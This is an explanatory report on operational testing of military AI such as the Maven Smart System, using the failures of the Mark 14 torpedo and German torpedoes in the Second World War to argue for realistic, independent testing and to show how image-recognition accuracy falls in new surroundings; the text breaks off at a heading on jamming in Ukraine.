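# What weapons that failed in combat teach about operational testing of military AI

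## What operational testing is, and which military AI it would cover

In operational testing, ordinary troops use a weapon or other military equipment in the field, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The testers then judge whether it is fit for war. In the United States, a 1983 law created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee this testing. The President appoints the director, a senior civilian official who is independent of the officials who buy weapons.

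Armed forces need such trials because a weapon can meet its specification and still fail the troops who use it. One example is the P-8A Poseidon, a US Navy patrol aircraft that Boeing adapted from its 737 airliner to hunt submarines and ships and to collect intelligence. According to DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft*, its flight performance met or exceeded the operational requirements. *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014) reported that Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said it was beating its key performance parameters (the main thresholds the Navy had set for it) "by a wide margin". Yet Michael Gilmore, then the Director, judged it "not effective" for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or for searching wide areas for submarines. Australian Aviation traced the verdict to operational tests between September 2012 and March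 2013, in which testers found problems with the radar, sensor integration and data transfer.

Harris and Gilmore could both have been right, because Harris was talking about parameters and Gilmore about missions. An aircraft can fly well to its search area and still fail to find a submarine there.

### Acceptance, developmental and operational tests

Suppose an army buys a new hand-held radio for its infantry. The contract requires a range of ten kilometres, a battery that lasts eight hours and a case that survives a drop onto concrete.

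While the radio is still being designed, engineers run developmental tests on it. The developer or the programme office, the government team that manages the purchase, is usually responsible for these tests. The engineers put prototypes in a cold chamber, measure the signal and drop the case until something cracks. They want to find faults while they are still cheap to fix and learn whether the design will meet its technical requirements.

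In an acceptance test, an inspector takes a sample of finished radios and checks it against the contract. The inspector tests their ten-kilometre range on open ground, runs a battery down and drops a few radios, and if they pass, the army pays. This is a useful way to check whether the supplier delivered what it promised.

For an operational test, an infantry platoon takes the same radios on a three-day exercise in a town, partly at night, while another unit plays the enemy and jams the signal. Testers watch whether orders arrive in time to act on. The platoon may discover that walls cut the range to a few hundred metres, that soldiers can't change channel in gloves, and that an eight-hour battery forces them to carry a rucksack full of spares. The supplier has still met the contract, which didn't cover these problems.

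In practice, developmental and operational testing overlap, and the Pentagon wants them to. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), its rulebook for operational testing, testers should use data from contractors' and developmental tests wherever the data pass a formal quality check. They should also make early trials more realistic, because a redesign costs less at that stage. But they must still hold separate operational tests, and by law the Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it.

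### The definition in US law

Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational test and evaluation as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of any item of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of a key component. Its purpose is to determine whether the item is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results. Congress amended the section in 2025 but kept this wording, as the updated text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows.

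Each phrase excludes something. "Field test" rules out relying on laboratory tests or computer models alone. For software that runs in a headquarters, the field is presumably the headquarters itself, staffed and busy, with data arriving at the usual rate and in the usual disorder.

The Department of Defense instruction includes weather and terrain, with their extremes, in "realistic combat conditions." Testers must also reproduce the threats and targets that a system will probably meet during its life, and the other equipment it has to work with. They must allow for what the Pentagon calls a contested environment, in which an enemy tries to disrupt, deceive or destroy whatever the troops are using. Of these conditions, a contractor's own trials are least likely to include an enemy who wants the equipment to fail.

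The phrase "typical military users" excludes the company's engineers and hand-picked crews. The Pentagon's instruction repeats this phrase from the law in its glossary, but its rules for conducting a test call for "trained operators". The two agree only if the operators in the test have had about as much training as the units will get, and a programme office that wants a good result has an incentive to give them more.

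The definition includes evaluating the results because test firings, however many, prove nothing until someone judges what they show. It doesn't mention the contract or the specification, so a radio that meets every clause could still fail, and one that falls short of its promised range could pass if it serves the platoon well.

Evaluators must judge a system's effectiveness and suitability. Operational effectiveness is how well the system helps representative users accomplish a mission in a representative environment. Under the Pentagon's formal definition, evaluators judge "the unit equipped with the system", so they grade the platoon with its radios, not the radio alone. Operational suitability is how well troops can use the system in the field and keep it working. This includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, manpower and how well the controls fit the people using them. In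 the example, the jamming and the walls concern effectiveness, while the gloves and the spare batteries mostly concern suitability.

Both ideas apply fairly easily to software. A targeting program would be effective if a staff using it struck the right targets in time, and suitable if its data feeds kept working, its models stayed up to date, and a newly posted officer could learn to use it properly.

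### The kinds of AI at issue

The Department of Defense has a separate manual for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI. That definition would cover even payroll software that uses AI. The difficult cases for operational testing are AI decision-support systems, which use AI to sort information or recommend actions to a person who decides, and especially AI targeting systems, which detect, nominate or rank possible targets. Three kinds of software do most of this work.

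Image recognition, also known as computer vision, marks objects in pictures. The Pentagon's best-known effort began modestly. According to Lawfare, a colleague of the Marine colonel Drew Cukor paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. The analysts' workload made the technology attractive. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls them spending sixteen-hour days in front of drone footage in *Written Statement for the Record*, which he gave to a House subcommittee in May 2026.

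Ranking software puts options in order, such as targets by priority or the aircraft and launchers that could hit a given target. Its output is harder to check than a box around a vehicle, since two competent officers may rank the same options differently.

Language models in a headquarters can summarise intelligence reports, answer an analyst's questions about them and draft possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in the thousands of detections that image recognition produces. The Pentagon gives its staff such models through a portal, GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.2 million users in May 2026 by Stanley's count. Some of the portal's tools offer guidance on the law of armed conflict.

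The testing rules do not cover all three equally. In conventional software, programmers write the decision logic, but these systems derive it from patterns in training data. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have already labelled, as most image recognition models do. Testers therefore had an official method for the white dot. The manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, so testers had no official method for the drafted course of action. The Pentagon promised to update the manual once testing procedures for generative AI had matured.

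### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled command system, combines all three sorts of software. Palantir, a data company, built it as part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The software can lay drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents over a single map. Computer-vision models scan the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it,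 and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models answer questions and suggest next steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the request to strike then goes up the chain of command. After a person approves it, a user can send the order from the same screen and watch the result.

An early run of this sequence took place one summer evening in 2020 at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the selection, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

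The soldiers belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which went on to develop the software through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. Probasco counts these exercises as operational tests within the development cycle, and they did have soldiers from real units at the controls and live fire at the end. But they only partly meet the definition in section 139. The rounds were fired at practice targets such as derelict tanks, which, unlike an enemy, don't try to hide. The developers also took part, which helps them improve the software but makes it harder to learn how well it works without them.

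The system has since spread well beyond the artillery. Stanley put the number of users at more than 50,000 in May 2026. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, now use it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes plans to add supply chains, force readiness and budgets. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to every command in the service, including the reserves, in October 2026. US forces have also relied on it in the war on Iran.

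This range of uses makes it hard to define "the item" under test. Gilmore could judge the P-8A mission by mission because the Navy had a list of missions for it. A program that finds launchers, tracks ammunition and helps with the budget might be effective at one of these jobs and useless at another, so a single verdict on "Maven" would mean very little.

Most of the public evidence so far concerns speed and manpower. Probasco found that about 20 people using the system could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. The figures support the claim about speed, but testing the claim about judgement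 requires a record of how often the people using the system were right.

### Where autonomous weapons differ

Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon's directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), reserves that term for a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on who exercises judgement about the target. A person exercises that judgement when Maven is used.

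These definitions depend on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The same recognition model could therefore mark trucks for an analyst in one system and steer a drone into them in another. Testers of an autonomous weapon chiefly have to judge the machine's choice of target, while testers of a decision-support system have to judge the choice a person makes after seeing the machine's advice, and a good model with an inattentive user can do as badly as a poor model.

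Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether such software works but how to extend it to more than three million users. An operational tester would first ask which mission it works for, in whose hands and against what enemy. Weapons that passed their tests and then failed in combat have taught testers eight practices for answering that:

- test under realistic conditions, with an enemy who adapts;
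- test the version that troops will receive, in the use they will make of it;
- test with typical operators;
- score the results by what matters in combat;
- run enough trials to tell performance from luck;
- give the job to a tester who is independent of the developer and the buyer;
- let a bad result delay fielding;
- keep learning from use after fielding.

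## The Mark 14 torpedo and testing under realistic conditions

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo passed its peacetime trials and then failed in combat, largely because the trials left out the conditions that made it fail. When American submarines took it to war in December 1941, it ran too deep, often exploded too early, and often didn't explode when it hit a ship squarely. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), a teaching text from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that during the defence of Luzon in the first weeks of the war, submarines fired at least 96 of these torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. Matthews estimates that the Navy took 21 months to find and correct the three faults.

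The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons branch, designed the Mark 14, and the Bureau's station at Newport, Rhode Island, built and tested it. Much of the evidence against the Bureau comes from its own official history of the war. ibiblio hosts one chapter of that history online, *Torpedoes*.

### How the torpedo worked

The Mark 14 was in effect a small unmanned submarine, about 21 feet long and 21 inches across. Compressed air pushed it out of the tube. An alcohol flame then turned a spray of water into steam that drove the turbines, and a gyroscope held the course. Crews could choose a speed of 46 knots for 4,500 yards or 31.5 knots for 9,000 yards, and nearly always chose the faster speed.

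Two instruments controlled the torpedo's depth. A hydrostat measured water pressure, which rises with depth, and a pendulum measured whether the nose pointed up or down. Together they moved the horizontal rudders until the pressure matched the depth the crew had set. In older torpedoes the pendulum had more influence, and a torpedo could cover most of its range before it recovered from its first dive. A newer mechanism, the Uhlan gear, gave priority to the hydrostat and brought the torpedo to the set depth almost at once.

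The warhead carried the Mark 6 exploder, a secret device of about 90 pounds that could set off the charge in two ways. The Navy mainly wanted the torpedo to explode underneath a ship. Since the First World War, shipbuilders had given warships a second, outer hull (a "blister") to absorb a hit from the side. Water confines an explosion in every direction except upwards, so a charge under a ship could break the keel, and one torpedo might do as much damage as several.

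The magnetic part of the exploder relied on the way a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the sequence. Water rushing past the torpedo spun an impeller, which powered a generator. A coil wound on a magnetic rod produced a small voltage as it moved through the Earth's field. The field changed suddenly under a ship, which changed the voltage. An electronic valve then switched current to a solenoid, which released a spring that drove the firing pins into an explosive cap. For safety, the exploder armed only after the torpedo had traveled about 450 yards.

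The contact part was a backup. A collision displaced a loose weight inside the exploder, which released the same spring. In older exploders the firing pin moved forwards along the length of the torpedo, so a harder hit drove it harder. In the Mark 6 it moved at right angles to the torpedo's path.

### Two live shots in 1926

Newport began work on the magnetic exploder in 1922 and had one ready four years later. In May 1926 its staff fired two torpedoes with live warheads at the L-8, an obsolete submarine. The first passed underneath and did not explode, and the second broke the hulk in two. The Bureau's history mentions only the successful shot.

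Both torpedoes that Newport fired were Mark 10s, an older type, because the Mark 14 did not yet exist. Two shots with one failure would have been weak evidence even for the Mark 10. The Navy never again fired this exploder with a live warhead at a ship before the war, so when the submarines sailed in 1941, nobody had exploded a Mark 14 against any target.

### Ten feet too deep

Newport did test the torpedoes in other ways, thoroughly by its own standards. It ran them on a range in Narragansett Bay and sent each one to the fleet with a log of its performance. For these runs the staff replaced the warhead with a water-filled exercise head, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and a boat could collect it. An instrument in the head recorded the depth.

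Vose (2004), a retired naval captain whose father was production officer at Newport, says in *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes* that that recorder was accurate but badly placed. It sat just behind the curve of the nose, where water speeds up and its pressure drops, so it showed the torpedo running shallower than it was. The hydrostat had a similar problem. The designers had moved it towards the tail, at a slight angle, where it no longer responded correctly to depth. Because the two errors matched, the logs showed torpedoes holding the depth the staff had set while they ran about ten feet below it.

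The exercise head contributed too. It had weighed about as much as the warhead for years, but the Bureau then raised the explosive charge in steps from 507 to 668 pounds, which made a live torpedo heavier in the nose than the one Newport had tested.

Newport occasionally checked the depth readings by firing torpedoes through nets, since a torpedo leaves a hole at its true depth. But nets are awkward to hang and drift in a current, so when the holes didn't match the recorder's readings, the staff discounted the net results.

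The fleet could not detect the fault either, because in exercises crews set their torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo, and nobody measured how far beneath. The one clear warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned and many surfaced with mud on their noses from the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer, who focused more on signs of poor maintenance than on the mud.

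Once the war began, submarine captains reported torpedoes passing under ships they should have hit. The Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942, but the team fired no test shots and blamed the crews. A staff officer whom Matthews quotes said he had to correct a torpedo's gyroscope that the team's leader had set backwards during an inspection.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in western Australia, then ran the test that Newport had distrusted. In June 1942 his crews hung a fishing net near Albany, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired at it from 850 yards with the torpedo's depth set at 10 feet. The hole in the net was at 25 feet. Further shots ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had balanced the torpedoes wrongly. This was worth checking, so Lockwood altered the exercise heads to correct the balance, repeated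 the test and got the same result. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of the US submarine force, credits a letter from Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, with finally getting the Bureau to act. On 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep. Submarines had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

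### Explosions short of the target

Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded before they reached the ship. Running deep had kept them out of the swell, which could jolt the delicate exploder into firing. At the correct depth they also entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, which could set off the exploder as much as 50 feet from the hull.

Through a periscope, an early explosion looked like a hit because the column of water rose directly in front of the target, so captains reported sinking ships that were undamaged. Partly for that reason, nobody knew how common the fault was. Submariners put it at about 10 per cent of shots and the Bureau at no more than 2 per cent. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that the Pacific submarines claimed 211 ships in 1942 and that postwar study of Japanese records cut the figure to 109. Early explosions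 cannot account for all of that difference, but they made it easy for captains to overclaim in good faith.

The Earth's magnetic field also varies from place to place. Off Rhode Island it points steeply down, while near the magnetic equator it runs almost level, so the same hull distorts it differently. Newport ran most of its exploder tests at its home latitude, but submarines fired the torpedo in the tropics and south of the equator. Matthews says that in some waters the exploder went off as soon as it armed. The Navy had once measured the field around a cruiser at the equator, in the early 1930s, but the Bureau was slow to see what this meant for its exploder.

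Secrecy removed the remaining chance of finding the magnetic exploder's faults in peacetime. The Bureau feared that an enemy who knew of the device would find a countermeasure, so until the summer of 1941 it gave the fleet a dummy exploder with no magnetic part. The practice of firing under target ships was useless for checking depth but, according to the history on ibiblio, would have been a good test of a magnetic exploder. In 1939 Newport had reported unexplained early explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were using the wrong tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, which proved inadequate.

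The worst day was 9 April 1943, when the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at short range at three Japanese aircraft carriers. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and the attack did only light damage to one carrier. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the exploder's magnetic feature. Cox dates the order to 24 June 1943, but the Bureau's history puts it a month later. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder at Newport and now commanded the submarines in the south-west Pacific, kept the feature in use until the spring of 1944.

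### Square hits that failed

With the magnetic feature off, detonation depended on the contact mechanism, and crews began to hear torpedoes strike hulls without exploding. In July 1943 the *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and kept firing at it while it lay still. Of the 15 torpedoes it fired, 11 were duds. The captain took the one remaining torpedo home for examination.

Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had crews fire torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. One failed to explode, and divers recovered it. The mechanism had released the firing pin, but the pin hit the cap too weakly. His staff then filled warheads with concrete, fitted them with live exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate to reproduce the shock of hitting a ship. Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the staff tilted the plate so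 that the warheads hit at a slant, the exploders worked every time.

The firing pin failed because it had to move sideways. In a square hit, the torpedo stopped so abruptly that the pin pressed hard against its guides, and the spring could not overcome the friction. A glancing hit was gentler, so a well-aimed torpedo was more likely to be a dud.

Newport had known of the friction. It tested the mechanism in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until torpedoes became faster. Nobody repeated the test at the new speed. Practice torpedoes could not have exposed the fault because they carried no live exploder and were designed not to hit anything. The remedy was a lighter pin. The *Barb* left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943 with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every boat had them.

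### How each fault masked the next

A torpedo can be a dud only if it reaches the ship, which requires it to run at the right depth and not explode on the way. In an invented example, a submarine fires 40 well-aimed torpedoes. Thirty pass underneath the target, 2 of the other 10 explode early, and half of the 8 that strike are duds, so the crew has 4 duds to report alongside 30 unexplained misses. If only the depth is corrected, the same 40 shots give 8 early explosions and 16 duds. If the magnetic feature is also switched off, there are 20 duds, five times as many as at first, even though the contact mechanism has not changed.

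The faults were harder to separate in practice, because they could also cancel out. Some torpedoes that should have struck a ship's side ran deep, passed beneath it and were set off by the magnetic exploder, so the captain recorded a success. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set the magnetic torpedoes to run ten feet under the keel. Because of the unknown ten-foot depth error, they ran about twenty feet under it, where the exploder often failed to fire and an explosion did little damage.

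Matthews argues that adequate operational testing, judged by independent evaluators, would have kept the Mark 14 from entering the war with these defects. That is probably right, but one realistic trial would not have been enough. A few live shots at a hulk in 1935 would mostly have shown torpedoes running too deep. Testers have to repeat the whole trial after each repair or test the later steps separately. The drop test took the second approach by dropping warheads onto a plate, so errors in running depth could not affect the result.

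### The Bureau's side

The Bureau had reasons to avoid live tests. A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, and a live shot destroyed it. Vose thinks that a proposal to blow up several torpedoes during the Depression would have horrified Washington. Stocks were also very small. Cox estimates that the 800 torpedoes submarines fired before the net tests amounted to roughly a year's production.

The Bureau also had some reason to suspect the crews. Some captains hit with more than 60 per cent of their shots and others, with the same equipment in the same waters, with fewer than 10 per cent. Many attacks took place at night, when it is hard to judge a target's speed. The reports that reached the Bureau were also misleading. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, which gave engineers little reason to redesign the firing pin. But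 the Bureau was blaming crew error for any failure it could not see on its own range, and it could have tested that explanation by looking at a net for ten minutes.

The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* goes further in the Bureau's defence. It shows that the Bureau developed later versions of the Mark 6, with an electric detonator in place of the mechanical pin, and a new exploder, the Mark 10, which dealt with the variation in the Earth's magnetic field. The article concludes that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling. But its evidence for these designs comes from manuals of October 1944 and 1945, a year or more after the fleet had made its own repairs. The manuals show that the Bureau could learn, which few critics denied, but they reveal little about 1941 to 1943. The article also compares the 1926 trial with the wartime radio fuze for anti-aircraft shells, for which the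 Bureau required a 50 per cent success rate before production. That comparison favours the fuze, which hit three targets out of three after many months of development and then went through extensive production testing.

*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a Montana State University dissertation, argues instead that failures were to be expected in such a complex weapon, and that the way institutions form beliefs made the Bureau's denial inevitable too. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since Lockwood belonged to the same navy and changed his mind when he saw the holes in the net. But if the dissertation is even partly right, it would be unwise to rely on a developer to notice that its own tests are unrealistic.

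### The German torpedo crisis

Germany's navy made many of the same mistakes at about the same time, so it is hard to blame the Mark 14's failures on the character of one American bureau. In October 1939 the submarine U-47 entered the British base at Scapa Flow and needed seven torpedoes, over two attacks, to sink an anchored battleship. Similar failures continued through the invasion of Norway in 1940, and depth-keeping problems lasted into 1942.

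*Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010) traces the German navy's torpedo failures to its trials. The navy approved its contact exploder in 1928 after two shots at a hanging plate. Both torpedoes missed the face of the plate and glanced off a beam attached to it, but both exploded, so officials recorded a success. Ten years later, more shots showed that the exploder became unreliable when the torpedo rolled to one side, as it would in Atlantic swell. The trials took place in sheltered water at Eckernförde, on the Baltic. To save torpedoes, the Germans, like the Americans testing the Mark 14, fitted them with dummy warheads and set them to run under the target.

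Technicians tested each magnetic exploder by passing it through a strong magnetic field to see whether it reacted. This could not show whether the exploder had the right sensitivity. One that is too sensitive fires early, and one that is not sensitive enough never fires. Dr Schreiber, one of the exploder's developers, later testified to having urged live firings in the open sea, without success. There were only two live shots at old ships, in tightly controlled conditions, and both worked.

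German depth trials also relied on an unreliable instrument, a recorder that did not work properly at the torpedo's top speed. In October 1938 a destroyer reported depth errors of up to four metres, but the torpedo testing establishment did not pass the report up the chain of command. Net firings in May 1939 showed that a new depth spring had not fixed the fault. The report on those firings went no further than the establishment's head, Admiral Oskar Wehr, who was later court-martialled over the failures.

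From 1937 the Germans had an advantage the Americans lacked, a separate trials command that sent ships detailed questionnaires about torpedo failures. Wright credits the German navy with diligence but blames its methods. A separate tester is of limited use if it works in the same calm bay and with the same dummy warheads as the developer.

Japan's navy, by contrast, fired live torpedoes at real target ships many times, at some danger to its own men. Cox attributes the reliability of its torpedoes to those trials.

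### What "realistic" has to mean

A test that looks like war can still miss a weapon's faults. The American fleet exercises of the 1930s used real warships and ordinary crews on the open sea, but they did not reveal any of the three faults in a way that anyone acted on. Dropping a block of concrete onto a plate in a dockyard looked nothing like war, yet it exposed the fault in the firing pin within ten drops.

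A test is realistic for a particular failure if it includes the conditions that affect that failure. For the Mark 14, these were the weight of a live warhead, the magnetic field of the waters where it would be used, and a square collision with steel at full speed. The testers also needed a way to measure depth that did not share the torpedo's own error. Nobody at Newport knew in advance that these mattered, or they would have dealt with them. A developer's list of what matters comes from the same understanding that produced the design, so it tends to leave out the conditions in which the design fails.

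Testers don't need to guess at a weapon's faults if they list how the trial differs from the expected use. Newport could have fit most of its list on one page: lighter head, no live exploder, one bay, one latitude, no impact. Each difference could hide a fault. The tester can remove it, run a separate trial to see whether it changes the result, or at least tell the users that nobody has checked. Trials should sample the range of latitudes, angles, sea states and other conditions the weapon will meet. When two measurements disagree, as the net and the recorder did, someone has to find out why before trusting either.

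Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, eventually ordered it not to adopt any torpedo device without tests in "conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle". The order is sound, but "as nearly as possible" does not specify which conditions to reproduce first when money is short.

One objection is that no test can copy war. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, wrote in February 1942 that it was "almost impossible to re-construct actual operational conditions" in trials, after a boat at sea had discovered another depth fault. Wehr, by contrast, complained that trials were too harsh. In 1938, 74 per cent of shots failed in trials of torpedoes that had come back from service in the Spanish Civil War, and he protested that the testers had imposed impossible conditions and damaged confidence in the weapon.

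These torpedoes had been aboard ships on operations, so they had received the treatment a torpedo normally gets. Wehr was partly right, because any machine will fail if it is tested harshly enough, and a trial harsher than anything in service proves little. But that did not apply here. The crews' confidence was not a good reason to object either, because they were going to find out about the failures anyway.

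Trials could have found all three faults in the Mark 14, although Dönitz was right that some faults will escape every trial. Lockwood's men found them in the middle of a war with what they had to hand: a fishing net, a cliff and a steel plate. The cost argument against testing also looks weak, at least in hindsight. Twenty live shots in the 1930s would have used up about $200,000 worth of torpedoes, while the 800 that submarines fired before the first net test off Albany cost about $8 million.

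## AI recognition, new surroundings and an enemy that adapts

Newport's depth recorder did not reveal the error in the Mark 14 torpedo's depth control because the recorder had the same error. Developers of image-recognition software risk something similar when they test it on pictures from the collection they trained it on. If every picture shows a desert in summer, a high score shows only that the software works in a desert in summer. Specialists call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use.

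### How an image recogniser goes wrong

An army that wants software to find tanks in drone video might collect 10,000 frames from summer flights over a desert and have people draw a box around every tank. The software turns each frame into a grid of numbers and runs them through a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable values, called weights. At first its answers are useless. A training program compares them with the boxes, changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this until most of the answers match.

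The model learns to recognise tanks from labelled boxes, not from a written description. Training favours any feature that correlates with those boxes, which in these frames includes dark shapes on pale ground and hard shadows. In sunlight, a shadow predicts a tank about as well as a turret does.

The software finds 90 per cent of the tanks in 1,000 frames that the engineers kept out of its training. The score is fair in that the software had never processed those frames, but they came from the same flights as the training frames, at the same height and in the same light.

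In January the army sends the software to a snow-covered country. The tank crews there have painted their vehicles white, the cloudy sky leaves no shadows, and the tracks in the snow are darker than the tanks. The software does the same calculations as before but now finds 30 per cent of the tanks, and it gives no warning because nothing has broken.

The overall score is an average of the scores in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If 5 per cent of the tanks in a test stand in snow, this software scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30, or 87 per cent. In a winter campaign where 80 per cent of the tanks stand in snow, it scores 42 per cent. A commander who has both scores can calculate this before the campaign, but nobody can do so for a condition that the test left out, such as a new kind of camouflage net.

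Testers could reason from a torpedo's design about which conditions might matter, but this is much harder with AI. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, most AI models do not learn in the field, and their calculations are mathematically predictable. But sensor noise, missing data and bad weather can make them fail in brittle, counter-intuitive ways that theory does not yet explain well.

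### Military results

An Air Force experiment went much like the invented one. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that did well with data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. The program estimated its own success rate at 90 per cent, so a user who relied on that estimate would not have known there was a problem.

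Project Maven's algorithms lost accuracy several times when they were used in new surroundings. The first ones learned mostly from drone video of the Middle East and nearby regions, because American drones were flying there. When special operators in Somalia tried them, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that after the algorithms had become good enough for the desert, their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different.

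In Ukraine in early 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not be used to judge whether a strike had worked. Manson puts the detection scores at 10 to 30 per cent. American staff gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the contractors retrain the algorithms. The retraining was done overnight, according to Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). The scores then began to recover.

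Retraining clearly helped, but not immediately. Kraus says Maven's findings began to be passed frequently to the Ukrainians in May, about three months into the war. The snow had melted by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Two years later, *NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, cited figures from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow.

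This comparison has several weaknesses. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably do worse there too. Manson says Maven's staff also struggled to compare algorithms with people because they had no baseline for human performance. They argued that the comparison was unfair anyway, since software can search far more ground than any analyst and leave a person to check what it finds. A rate of correct identifications also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal when real targets are rare.

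Image recognition has improved since 2024, so 60 per cent is a poor guide to what a new model could do. Newer public evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and by the summer of 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless reports that accuracy at sea is lower than anyone would want. She adds in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt tracking. On land, ExecutiveGov reported that the commander of the Army's 4th Infantry Division said after an exercise called Ivy Sting 2 that its AI did well on single targets, and that tests with several at once would come later. The switch from one missile to several was among the changes that defeated the Air Force program.

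### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Unlike snow, an enemy will deliberately look for whatever the software misses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, saw how easy such gaps could be to find during Squad X, a programme it conceived in 2016 to give infantry squads better sensors, robots and weapons, as AFCEA describes.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts an exercise described in a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, engineers trained a robot's detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

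All eight Marines reached the system undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another stripped a fir tree and walked forward behind it. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". The system missed them because it had learned to detect a walking person, and none of them looked like one.

This was a game with eight players, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. The Marines had also spent a week with the machine, so they knew more about it than a real enemy would at first. But their tricks needed no technical skill, and any human sentry would have noticed giggling from inside a box. The system would probably have scored well on a larger set of recorded videos of walking Marines, even if the engineers had carefully kept those videos out of the training data. The game worked as a test because the Marines were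 free to choose what to do and had a reason to win.

### Jamming in Ukraine

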